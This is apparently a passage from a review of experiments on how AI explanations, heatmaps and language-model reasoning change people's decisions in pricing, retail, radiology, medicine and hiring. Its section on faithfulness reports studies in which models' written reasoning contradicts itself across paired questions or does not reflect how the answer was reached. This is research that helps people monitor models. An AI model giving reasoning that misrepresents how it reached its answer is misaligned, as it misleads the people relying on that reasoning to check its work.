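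These models were simple and the participants were members of the public, so the results are mainly of historical interest to anyone designing a display for experts. But they show that understanding how a model works is different from noticing when it is wrong. A note that an apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms helped participants notice when the model was wrong more than the formula did.

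### Two effects of one explanation

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for opposing effects within a single explanation. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and compared their answers before and after they saw a model's answer. About half also saw a SHAP list of the car's most influential features. The model was originally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right on only half of the cars.

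Advice that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss, so only the explanation could provide a good reason to follow it. Participants received no feedback, so they could not know how often the advice was right. Out of 12 cars, they changed a right answer to a wrong one on about one car on average, and a wrong answer to a right one on 0.6, so the AI made them less accurate overall.

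After the task, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the result. Those who saw explanations found it more transparent. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings related to the number of right answers that people gave up:

| Path from perceived transparency to giving up right answers | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
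| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI more responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer right answers. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both of these went with giving up more right answers. Together, these two associations outweighed the first, so people who found the AI more transparent gave up more right answers overall.

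This account of how an explanation can both help and harm the same person is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the experimental design suggests. The researchers varied only whether people saw an explanation. They measured perceived transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey at the end, and people who already trust a system may call it transparent for that reason. Seeing an explanation correlated only weakly with giving up right answers (0.105) and hardly at all with correcting wrong ones (0.039), and with 200 people both correlations could easily be due to chance. Matschak and colleagues therefore provide better evidence about people who feel they understand an AI than about the effect of showing people a SHAP list.

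### Overruling a model that people understand

People who understand a model can also trust it too little. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large fashion company with employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (MIT Sloan School of Management).

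For half of the decisions, the employees received recommendations from a model they could understand, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model they could not understand, which used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. The employees accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations and did better with them. Where the two models performed similarly, overruling the simple one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

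To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues conducted 31 interviews with 14 people at the company, ten of them decision-makers and the rest managers and developers. When the simple model made a surprising recommendation, employees tried to work out how it had calculated the number, and often made up a story that linked the sales figures to the recommendation. In an invented example, a store sold 12 bags last week, 8 the week before and 10 the week before that. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average is 10.4. An employee can see that last week's 12 pulled the average up, remember a street festival nearby, and send 8 bags instead. The story may be true, but many others could fit the same three numbers.

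DeStefano and colleagues call it overconfident troubleshooting when people reject a recommendation because they think they understand the processes behind it better than they do. The machine-learning model gave employees nothing to troubleshoot. Employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it, which reassured them when they were unsure. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of these two factors.

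That makes it hard to say how much being able to understand the model mattered. The models also used different data. An employee who knew that a three-week average ignores an upcoming promotion had a sound reason to depart from it, and disclosing a model's inputs gives people reasons of this kind. The harm to sales suggests that most departures lacked such a reason, or that employees adjusted by the wrong amount. The experiment is a reason not to assume that people will accept a model they can follow, but it does not justify hiding how a model works. It also didn't test whether employees would accept a simple model's recommendations if respected colleagues had helped build it.

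In the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's formula did too little to correct a large error, while employees at the fashion company overruled reasonable recommendations too often. Experience may partly explain the difference. The apartment participants were online workers who had just learned about the prices, while the fashion employees did this job every day and had plenty of experience to build stories from. People in both settings could not tell from the explanation which of the model's outputs were wrong.

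### Heatmaps that helped experts

Explanations have helped professionals considerably in some visual tasks. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested heatmaps with workers at a Siemens electronics factory and with radiologists in the United States (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 2024).

In the first experiment, every factory worker on one shift inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects such as missing or wrong components. All the workers saw an image of a faultless product for comparison, along with an AI's score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of where the defect seemed to be. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap. The table gives balanced accuracy,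 which is the average of the accuracy on defective products and the accuracy on faultless ones (or on X-rays with and without lesions).

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

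The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the products and 82.2% on the X-rays. With only the score, both groups did worse than the AI. With heatmaps, both did slightly better than the AI on average, and so reached complementarity. The heatmaps didn't slow down the workers, who took about five seconds per product with either display.

The two groups improved in different ways. The factory workers followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while the radiologists followed it more in both cases. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong predictions grew from 80 to 96 percentage points for the workers, but only from 30 to 33 for the radiologists. Most of the radiologists' gain therefore looks like the effect Bansal and colleagues described, in a setting where following the AI more happened to improve decisions.

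Relying more on the AI helped the radiologists because they tend to raise false alarms. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, but the reported averages imply that heatmaps reduced their false alarms from about 32% of the healthy X-rays to about 23%. The AI alone raised false alarms on only about 7% of the healthy X-rays, but it missed 29% of the lesions. Senoner and colleagues point out that missing a lesion is worse than suspecting one that isn't there, which would make radiologists reluctant to clear a doubtful X-ray. A heatmap that highlighted a harmless spot may have given some of them enough reason to clear the X-ray. If the AI's main fault had been raising false alarms, the same increase in reliance could have made their decisions worse.

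A factory worker who sees a spot highlighted on a heatmap can compare it with the same place on the reference image and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist can look at the highlighted spot too, but she often can't tell from the image alone whether it is a lesion. People who estimate the price of an apartment or a car have nothing to look at that would settle the question, and the fashion employees had to wait for the sales figures. How easily people can check an output may thus matter more than which type of explanation they see, which would fit Haag's finding that the type made no detectable difference. But the studies differ in many other ways, including the accuracy of the AI and the experience of the users, so comparing them can suggest this hypothesis but not confirm it.

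Another limit of ordinary explanations is that they highlight whatever most affected the output, even if the user has already noticed it. A radiologist gains little from a heatmap of an obvious lesion. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026), a research group at Northwestern University, describes a version of SHAP called ILIV-SHAP, which highlights information that complements what people already use. The display that helped people in the house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues highlighted this kind of information. To build such a display, a developer needs records of the decisions people make without the model.

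## Showing written reasoning to people who cannot check it

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than a SHAP list or a heatmap but not always easier to check. People often ask a chatbot about medicine or physics because they can't work out the answer themselves, so they may not be able to tell whether the reasons are sound either.

### Where the text comes from

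The text shown with an answer may be written before or after the model answers. Raw reasoning, also called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, is text that the model generates before its answer. It can run to hundreds of steps and include false starts. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of this text instead. A justification is text that a model writes after the answer to support it, so it cannot have influenced the answer.

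The raw reasoning for the bottle forecast might include a first estimate of 130, a note that this estimate left out the season, and a new calculation. A summary might mention only the season and the final forecast of 100. A justification would give reasons for 100, and the model could have written an equally smooth one for 130.

Users may prefer text that is further from the model's actual work. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people said that raw reasoning helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 56.5% of cases. They said the same of justifications in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written these after seeing only the question and the answer.

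### Whether the text reflects what produced the answer

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a path from the question through the reasoning to the answer. Unfaithful reasoning may still look plausible, but the model can go straight from the question to the answer without using it.

Researchers can't observe this process directly, so they look for behaviour that the written reasoning doesn't explain. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. One pair asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered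 "no" to both. For one question it compared the hemispheres, and for the other it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was far more accurate on one version than on the other and leaned towards the same answer on similar questions. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which reason at length before answering. These low rates cover only one kind of unfaithfulness. Some of the contradictions may not reflect unfaithful reasoning, since a change of wording can lead a model to recall different facts.

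A model can also settle on its answer long before its text shows it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity at each point in the reasoning. On fairly easy questions that mostly required recall, the classifier could often predict the answer near the start, while a second AI that read only the text could not do so until much later. Stopping the reasoning early removed up to 80% of the text with similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, the text matched the internal signs of an answer more closely as the reasoning progressed, especially in DeepSeek R1, and stopping early could remove at most 30% of the text.

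Even when an AI's written reasoning affects its answer, a reader may not be able to tell which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted models from each step of their reasoning 50 times and recorded how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model questioned its own work twice in similar words. The first time made no difference, but the second time it found a sign error, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read only the text were poor at identifying the steps that mattered.

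The faithfulness of written reasoning varies with the model and the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models and found that, for most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary to the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models were also more faithful than other models, though that work used only one kind of test.

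But a faithful account can describe a bad process. Suppose the bottle model lowers its forecast on the assumption that demand falls in autumn, and its written reasoning includes that assumption. If this shop sells just as many bottles in autumn, the forecast is wrong even though the text is faithful. A new manager who doesn't know the shop couldn't notice the mistake. Conversely, a justification written afterwards can contain a valid proof, and anyone able to follow the proof should accept the answer, however the model found it.

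### When convincing text is not evidence

How much a reader should learn from a convincing text depends on how often the model produces such a text for right answers and how often for wrong ones. The ratio of these two rates is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of such a text if the answer is right / chance of such a text if it is wrong)

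Suppose an AI is right 73% of the time, so the odds that its answer is right are 2.7 to 1. If it writes equally convincing text for right and wrong answers, the text is no evidence that the answer is right, and reading it should leave the odds at 2.7 to 1. A reader who assumes that text this convincing is twice as likely to come with a right answer as with a wrong one will raise the odds to 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%, even when the answer is wrong.

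Her assumption would be more reasonable if a person had written the text. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Graeber and colleagues, which found that the quality of people's explanations gives some indication of how reliable they are. People who are unsure tend to hesitate or hedge, but a language model can write fluently whether or not its answer is reliable.

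However, Khanna and colleagues assume in their theory that the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. They did not measure how convincing the texts were for right and wrong answers. The ratio also depends on the reader. A pharmacist may see that a recommendation relies on an outdated guideline, while a patient may find the same paragraph as convincing as any other. Private information, a source to open or a visible inconsistency can also help readers tell good reasons from bad ones. Without any of these, they have little to judge by except how the text reads.

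### An experiment with medical students

Khanna and colleagues tested how explanations affect decisions when the AI is right and when it is wrong. They recruited 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in Wuhan, who each answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each question, the students divided 100 percentage points among the options, saw advice from GPT-4o and then divided the points again. The students knew that the AI was right more than 70% of the time, and its actual accuracy was 73%. They had averaged 62% on a set of practice questions.

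About half of the students also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning. One paragraph compared a heart patient's cholesterol and triglyceride levels with the recommended targets and explained why one drug was a better first choice than another. The table shows the average probability that students assigned to the right drug after seeing the advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
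| Advice with explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Change | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

The explanations moved students towards the AI's answer whether that answer was right or wrong, much as explanations of predictive models did in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The effects were larger when the student and the AI disagreed. When a student had first favoured the right drug and the AI recommended a wrong one, the explanation lowered the final probability of the right drug from 35.7% to 21.3%. When the student had been wrong and the AI was right, the explanation raised that probability from 74.6% to 88.4%.

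Students relied on the AI too much even without explanations. Khanna and colleagues measured how far students moved toward the AI's answer, then calculated how accurate an ideal reasoner would have to think the AI was to move as far. When the AI was right, this implied accuracy was 84% without an explanation and 88% with one. When it was wrong, the figures were 76% and 79%. The AI's actual accuracy was 73%, so explanations account for only 4 of the 15 percentage points between 73% and 88%.

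Khanna and colleagues also conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because they increased how often students changed their minds, and did so more when the AI was wrong. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because wrong advice contradicts a fairly competent student more often than right advice does. Even an ideal reasoner would therefore tend to revise more after wrong advice. Anything that makes students give the AI more weight will widen this difference, even if they are no worse at judging its advice.

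A further comparison concerned probabilities. Some students saw one recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. One might expect the probabilities to encourage caution, but the explanation did more harm when students saw them. These are the average final probabilities of the right drug when the AI's first choice was wrong:

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
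|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% | −3.1 points |
| Top two with probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% | −6.6 points |

This is better described as the probabilities helping when the AI was wrong, and the explanation undoing most of that help. Khanna and colleagues say the probabilities made the harm worse, but students who saw both probabilities and an explanation still gave the right drug a higher probability than students who saw a single recommendation without an explanation (11.6% against 10.4%). Part of the help probably came from the second drug on the display, which may sometimes have been the right one. The difference between 3.1 and 6.6 points is also small compared with its margin of error, so it could be due to chance.

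### When the harm outweighs the benefit

Because the AI was right in 73% of cases, the explanations helped on average:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = +3.3 points

Students could have gained this much just by following the AI more closely. A student who always put all 100 points on the AI's answer would have given the right drug an average probability of 73%, more than any of the four groups did (67.7% to 72.1%).

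With a less accurate AI, the same two effects could cancel out. If p is the AI's accuracy and the effects stay fixed, the gain disappears when

p × 6.3 = (1 − p) × 4.9

which gives p = 4.9/11.2, or about 44%. The estimate of the harm is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 8.0 points. At the ends of that interval, the break-even accuracy would be 23% or 56%.

However, the effects would probably change with the AI's accuracy. People who knew that an AI was right only 44% of the time might give its explanations less weight. An AI that was right 95% of the time would make fewer errors, but those errors might be harder to notice. So 44% is a useful reference point for this experiment, but a hospital could not adopt it as a threshold.

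It also treats all errors as equally costly. Suppose students' own mistakes usually mean a slightly less effective drug, while the AI's mistakes include drugs that are dangerous for the patient. A point of accuracy lost when the AI is wrong may then matter k times as much as a point gained when it is right, and the break-even accuracy becomes

4.9k / (6.3 + 4.9k)

| Relative cost of errors when the AI is wrong (k) | Break-even accuracy |
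|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3.5 | 73% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 89% |

With the AI in this experiment, explanations would do more harm than good if those errors were more than about three and a half times as serious. Whoever chooses the display therefore needs to know how many mistakes the AI makes and what kinds.

Khanna and colleagues estimate that explaining every recommendation would be worth $1.82 billion a year worldwide, and that explaining them only to less competent doctors would be worth $2.59 billion. They assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year, a cost of $11,000 per error, and the same effects on practising doctors as on these students.

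The calculations also appear to contain two mistakes. On those assumptions, a gain of 3.3 percentage points would be worth about $180 billion, a hundred times the published figure. The more serious mistake is in the comparison between policies. It uses a gain of 4.7 points for the policy of explaining only to less competent students, but that is the gain among those students alone. The other half of students would see no explanation, so the average gain would be only about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 points from explaining to everyone. The proposal to explain only the recommendations in which the AI is confident has the same problem.

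Some people may still do better without explanations. Students who were relatively accurate but unsure of themselves gained 3.6 points when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, for a net loss of 0.7. But the analysis was exploratory and the groups were small, and a net loss this small could easily be due to chance.

### Raw reasoning, summaries and arguments for and against

The medical students saw only one kind of text. Palod and colleagues compared several kinds, using difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow some of the subject matter but would rarely be able to solve the problems. Each person judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were right. Four were, and each correct judgement earned 25 cents.

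There were 25 people for each of five displays. One group saw only the answer, which came from DeepSeek R1. The others also saw its raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, a justification of the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. The last column of the table gives what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. (They tallied some columns slightly differently, so the figures don't all match exactly.)

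| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

People made the same share of correct judgements whether they saw the AI's raw reasoning or arguments for and against its answer. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw raw reasoning accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones. Those who saw arguments on both sides accepted somewhat more right answers and somewhat fewer wrong ones.

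In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the raw reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so in this sample it helped them tell the two apart. Only the justification made people accept more wrong answers, and the increase was less than 4 points. By the study's definition, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that reasoning traces and justifications increase false trust and are "persuasive but not informative".

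Showing arguments for and against an answer made people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. The paper describes this as the only display that did both, but the summary also did, to a lesser extent. Two-sided arguments were also not clearly best for the people who most needed help. Among those who said they could not solve a problem, 58.9% of judgements were correct with raw reasoning, 56.7% with two-sided arguments and 46.7% with only the answer.

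These comparisons are all imprecise because each display produced only about 200 judgements. Even if those judgements were all independent, the 6.6-point advantage of the two best displays over the answer alone would have a 95% interval from about −3 to +16 points. So the experiment can't establish that any of the texts helped, or that one was better than another. It does give a reason to doubt that raw reasoning is always equally persuasive for right and wrong answers.

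The tie at 60.4% also depends on the AI being right half the time. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would judge about 69% of answers correctly with raw reasoning and 65% with arguments on both sides. Accepting every answer would make them correct 80% of the time. Two-sided arguments are a better option when the AI is often wrong or when accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful.

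A larger experiment also suggests that two-sided arguments help mainly when the AI is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two answers to choose from, and the AI's answer was right for three of the four. Everyone discussed the questions with a chatbot based on an early OpenAI model, but half first read its arguments for both answers. The people who read the arguments gave the right final answer 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the AI alone. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

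People who had read both sides were more accurate when the AI was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. They also moved less towards the AI's answers in general, multiplying the odds they gave those answers by about 3 on average, while the others multiplied theirs by about 5. A factor of 3 is justified for an AI that is right three times out of four, but their final probabilities were slightly worse than the other group's on a standard score that penalises confident mistakes. Arguments on both sides may help reduce over-reliance, but neither experiment shows that they improve decisions overall.

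### Errors that readers miss

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people spot mistakes in an AI's reasoning by planting errors. Each of the 800 participants saw one example, with a picture, a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. The rest left out an important step, contradicted itself, or included an invented detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7.

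| Reasoning | Reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

These rates imply that readers learn little from finding no error in a piece of reasoning. People found no error in 84.5% of the sound examples and 60.6% of those with a missing step, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. If a piece of reasoning is equally likely to be sound or to lack an important step, finding no error should raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to 58%. If the possible flaw is a contradiction instead, the probability rises to 73%.

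Missing steps are hard to notice because there is no text to point to. Some participants may also have seen the gap but thought the step too obvious to mention, so 39.4% could understate how well people spot serious omissions. On the other hand, Park and colleagues asked participants directly whether there was an error. People who read an explanation during ordinary work get no such reminder and may notice fewer omissions.

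People also reported errors more often when the text used cautious words such as "might" or "perhaps" (50.4% of examples) than when it used confident words such as "definitely" (40.5%). Both figures include examples with sound reasoning. Trust in the AI hardly differed between the two kinds of wording. People who overlooked a planted error trusted the AI almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23), while those who noticed one trusted it less (1.99).

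The experiment concerned moral judgements, which have no answer key, and measured whether people noticed flaws, not whether they made better decisions. The results may differ for a diagnosis or a sales forecast. But missing steps are common in practice. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, review unaltered reasoning from six models, it found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the examples.

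A developer could use a second AI to look for gaps before people see the text. An AI checker told to look specifically for missing steps found 90% of the planted omissions, but it also raised false alarms on half of the sound examples. When given a more general list of possible errors, it found 79% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 20% of the sound examples.

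## Showing written reasoning to people who hold private information

An AI checker that reads only the text can find a missing step but not a fact the model never had. A human reader may know that fact. For example, a manager who has interviewed a job candidate knows something relevant to the decision that isn't in the model's reasons. She might notice the gap and correct for it, or she might find the reasons so convincing that she gives her own impression less weight.

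### A hiring experiment

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 752 people, about 61% of whom had some experience of hiring. Participants played a hiring manager and decided whether to hire each candidate. The inputs that mattered were education, work experience and personality fit. The AI never saw personality fit, and the researchers told participants so.

The experiment had two phases, each with training and then 20 rounds of decisions. Participants had private information, the candidate's personality fit, in only one phase. In each round they made a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned $4 plus a bonus of up to $3 per phase, and learned their total earnings at the end.

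A third of the participants saw only the AI's recommendation, a third also saw brief reasoning, and a third also saw extensive reasoning. In an example from the study, the AI recommends against hiring a candidate with the lowest score for education and a middling score for experience. The brief reasoning is about 60 words long and gives one reason, that the company had turned down someone with the same experience and a much better education. The extensive reasoning adds two more reasons and is about three times as long.

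| With private information | Recommendation only | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the private information | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

The reasoning made people agree with the AI slightly more often, by less than one decision in 20, although it contained nothing about personality fit. The gain from private information was about 11% smaller with brief reasoning and 18% smaller with extensive reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that reasoning causes over-trust, which crowds out what people know. That wording is strong, since even people who saw extensive reasoning kept more than four-fifths of the gain.

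In the phase without private information, showing the reasoning slightly raised agreement and made people modestly more accurate, much as explanations had done for the medical students. This may have left less for private information to add, so part of the smaller gain in the second row of the table may not be harm caused by the reasoning.

### Reasons built on incomplete cases

The AI based its recommendation on ten past candidates. It saw their education and experience, each scored from 1 to 5, and whether the company had hired them. Five of the ten in the study's example were:

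| Education | Experience | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 2 | Yes |

The first three candidates were equally well educated, and the company hired the one with the least experience. The last two had identical scores and different outcomes, so something other than education and experience must have caused the difference, perhaps personality fit or chance.

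The AI's text nevertheless uses the second candidate as a precedent. According to the text, hiring the new candidate would be hard to justify because the company rejected the second, who had the same experience and a far better education. But if the company rejected that person for poor personality fit, the rejection is no evidence against someone who fits well. The reasoning leaves out personality fit and may also attribute its effect to education and experience, which makes the case against the new candidate look stronger than it is.

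A manager who thought about this could discount the precedent. The brief text gives her little help because it mentions none of the conflicting cases. The extensive text mentions that the company had hired someone with a good education and less experience, but only to point out that the new candidate doesn't match that profile either.

The extensive and brief texts were both closer to justifications than to raw reasoning, even though they read like thinking in progress. The raw reasoning, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was too long to read in the time available, so the researchers had a language model rewrite it. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, told as if the writer were still working it out. For the brief version, they asked for the first adequate reason and an unambiguous decision.

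This rewriting probably removed the part most useful to someone with private information. Suppose the AI rejects one candidate by a wide margin and another only narrowly. A good personality fit should overturn the narrow rejection much more easily. If the AI went back and forth over the second candidate, its raw reasoning might have shown that the decision was close, whereas three supporting reasons make both rejections look equally firm. The experiment is therefore good evidence about short, one-sided reasons but much weaker evidence about raw reasoning.

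### Two kinds of transparency, two different effects

In the demand-forecasting experiments of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, a sentence naming the algorithm's input helped people use their private information. In the hiring experiment, written reasoning seems to have made it harder for people to use theirs. The result of the house-price experiment by Holstein and colleagues falls between these two.

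| | Demand forecasting | House prices | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What differed between groups | Whether people read which input the algorithm used | Whether people read which inputs the model lacked, and how often | Whether people saw reasoning, and how much |
| Who had been told what the AI knew or lacked | Only those who read the sentence | Only those who saw a prompt | Everyone |
| Answer required | A number | A price | Hire or do not hire |
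| Result | 25% less error | No significant change in accuracy | More agreement, smaller gain from private information |

The results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. The forecasting experiment tested the effect of telling people what information the AI lacked. Everyone in the hiring experiment already knew this, so comparing the groups measured only what seeing the AI's reasoning added to that knowledge.

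An invented case shows how the two effects can differ. Suppose the AI's recommendation not to hire is worth odds of 3 to 1 against a candidate, an excellent personality fit is worth 4 to 1 in favour, and the two are independent. The combined odds are 4 to 3 in favour, a 57% chance that hiring is right, so the manager should hire.

A manager who doesn't know what the AI lacks may assume that it has already considered personality fit. She then leaves out her own 4 to 1 evidence, so her odds stay at 1/3 (25%) and she turns the candidate down. Input disclosure corrects this mistake by letting her know that she should use her own evidence. Another manager knows that the AI lacks personality fit, but reads a fluent comparison with past candidates that makes the recommendation feel like 5 to 1 evidence against the candidate. Her odds are 4/5 (44%), and she also turns the candidate down, because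 the persuasive reasoning has made her overestimate the evidence on the other side.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) similarly distinguishes how far the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's from how much the person trusts the AI, and its model treats these as separate problems with different remedies. Its experiment gives a precise estimate of trust but only a rough one of people's awareness of overlap, because the overlap in the experiment was small.

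In the hiring experiment, participants could see everything the AI knew about the candidate, so the two sets of information overlapped heavily. If a participant had already rejected a candidate for a weak education, reading AI reasons that focused on the same weakness could therefore encourage correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent.

Reasoning could also have a benefit that this experiment could not detect. A manager who uses an ordinary chatbot may have no list of the information it had. If its reasoning discusses education and experience at length but never mentions personality, she can guess that it had no information about personality. Reasoning would then be a crude form of input disclosure, and an unreliable one, because a model can use information that its written reasoning omits. To test whether this works, researchers would have to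 vary both whether people see the reasoning and whether they are told which input is missing. Reasoning might help the people who are not told.

### Other explanations for the hiring result

The effort of reading is another possible cause, besides persuasive reasons. People who have just read a paragraph about education may pay less attention to personality. Chen, Gao and Liang partly controlled for this by showing people who got no text a message that the AI was thinking, for as long as the brief text took to appear. The text appeared word by word at 20 words a second, as it does in many chatbots. At that speed a 60-word text appears in three seconds, but most people need about 15 seconds to read it properly, so the control matched the waiting time but not the effort of reading.

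Reading effort was probably not the main cause, because brief reasoning raised agreement by 4 points and tripling its length added only another 0.4. But the gain from private information fell further with the longer text, from 16.2% to 15.0%, so length may have distracted people from personality fit without making the AI much more convincing.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a conceptual paper and not an experiment, offers a different explanation. It argues that visible reasoning makes a system look like a thinking agent, and that people defer to it when they also see it as an authority with superior abilities. The hiring texts were well suited to create that impression because they were written in the first person and appeared gradually. If this explanation is right, the quality of the reasons would matter fairly little.

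People may also have forgotten what the AI lacked, since they had been told about it but the reasoning never repeated it. In the house-price experiment, too, only the repeated reminders clearly changed how people combined the information.

A new version of the hiring experiment could separate these explanations by adding four displays:

- The same reasons as a plain list that appears all at once. If people were deferring to an apparent thinker, agreement should fall back towards 77%.
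- A text of the same length with no reasons in it, such as a description of the scoring scale. If reading effort was the problem, the gain from private information should shrink anyway.
- The same reasons, followed by a sentence saying that the model did not know the candidate's personality fit and that a strong fit could reverse the recommendation. If people had lost sight of the gap, most of the lost gain should return.
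- That sentence without any reasons. Otherwise, a good result for the third display could come entirely from the reminder, in which case the reasons would still be doing harm.

If the reasons themselves persuade people, the plain list should raise agreement about as much as the original text did, and the added sentence should undo only part of the harm. This seems the most likely outcome, but existing data can't rule out the others.

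The closest 2026 test of telling people about an AI's limitation is *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), though it used neither written reasoning nor private information. In the study, 418 people in the United Kingdom rated an AI's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Everyone saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap for each image, but each person got one of five introductions to the system. One introduction warned that blurring, rotating or brightening an image could change the prediction a great deal even though the lesion was the same.

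Only that warning reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's actual performance. Which set of 15 images people saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. Ventura and colleagues also measured ratings, not decisions, and fragility is a different kind of limitation from a missing input. The results therefore give some reason to think that people can apply a stated limitation to single cases, but not yet that doing so stops a persuasive text from leading them to disregard their private information.

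### Evaluators with real proposals

The hiring task was artificial, since real candidates don't come with three tidy inputs. A real manager may hold her impression of someone she has met more firmly than a fact she has read. But she may also find that impression harder to put into words, which would make it easier for a well-written paragraph to outweigh it.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic task in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In their field experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked without AI, some saw only an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

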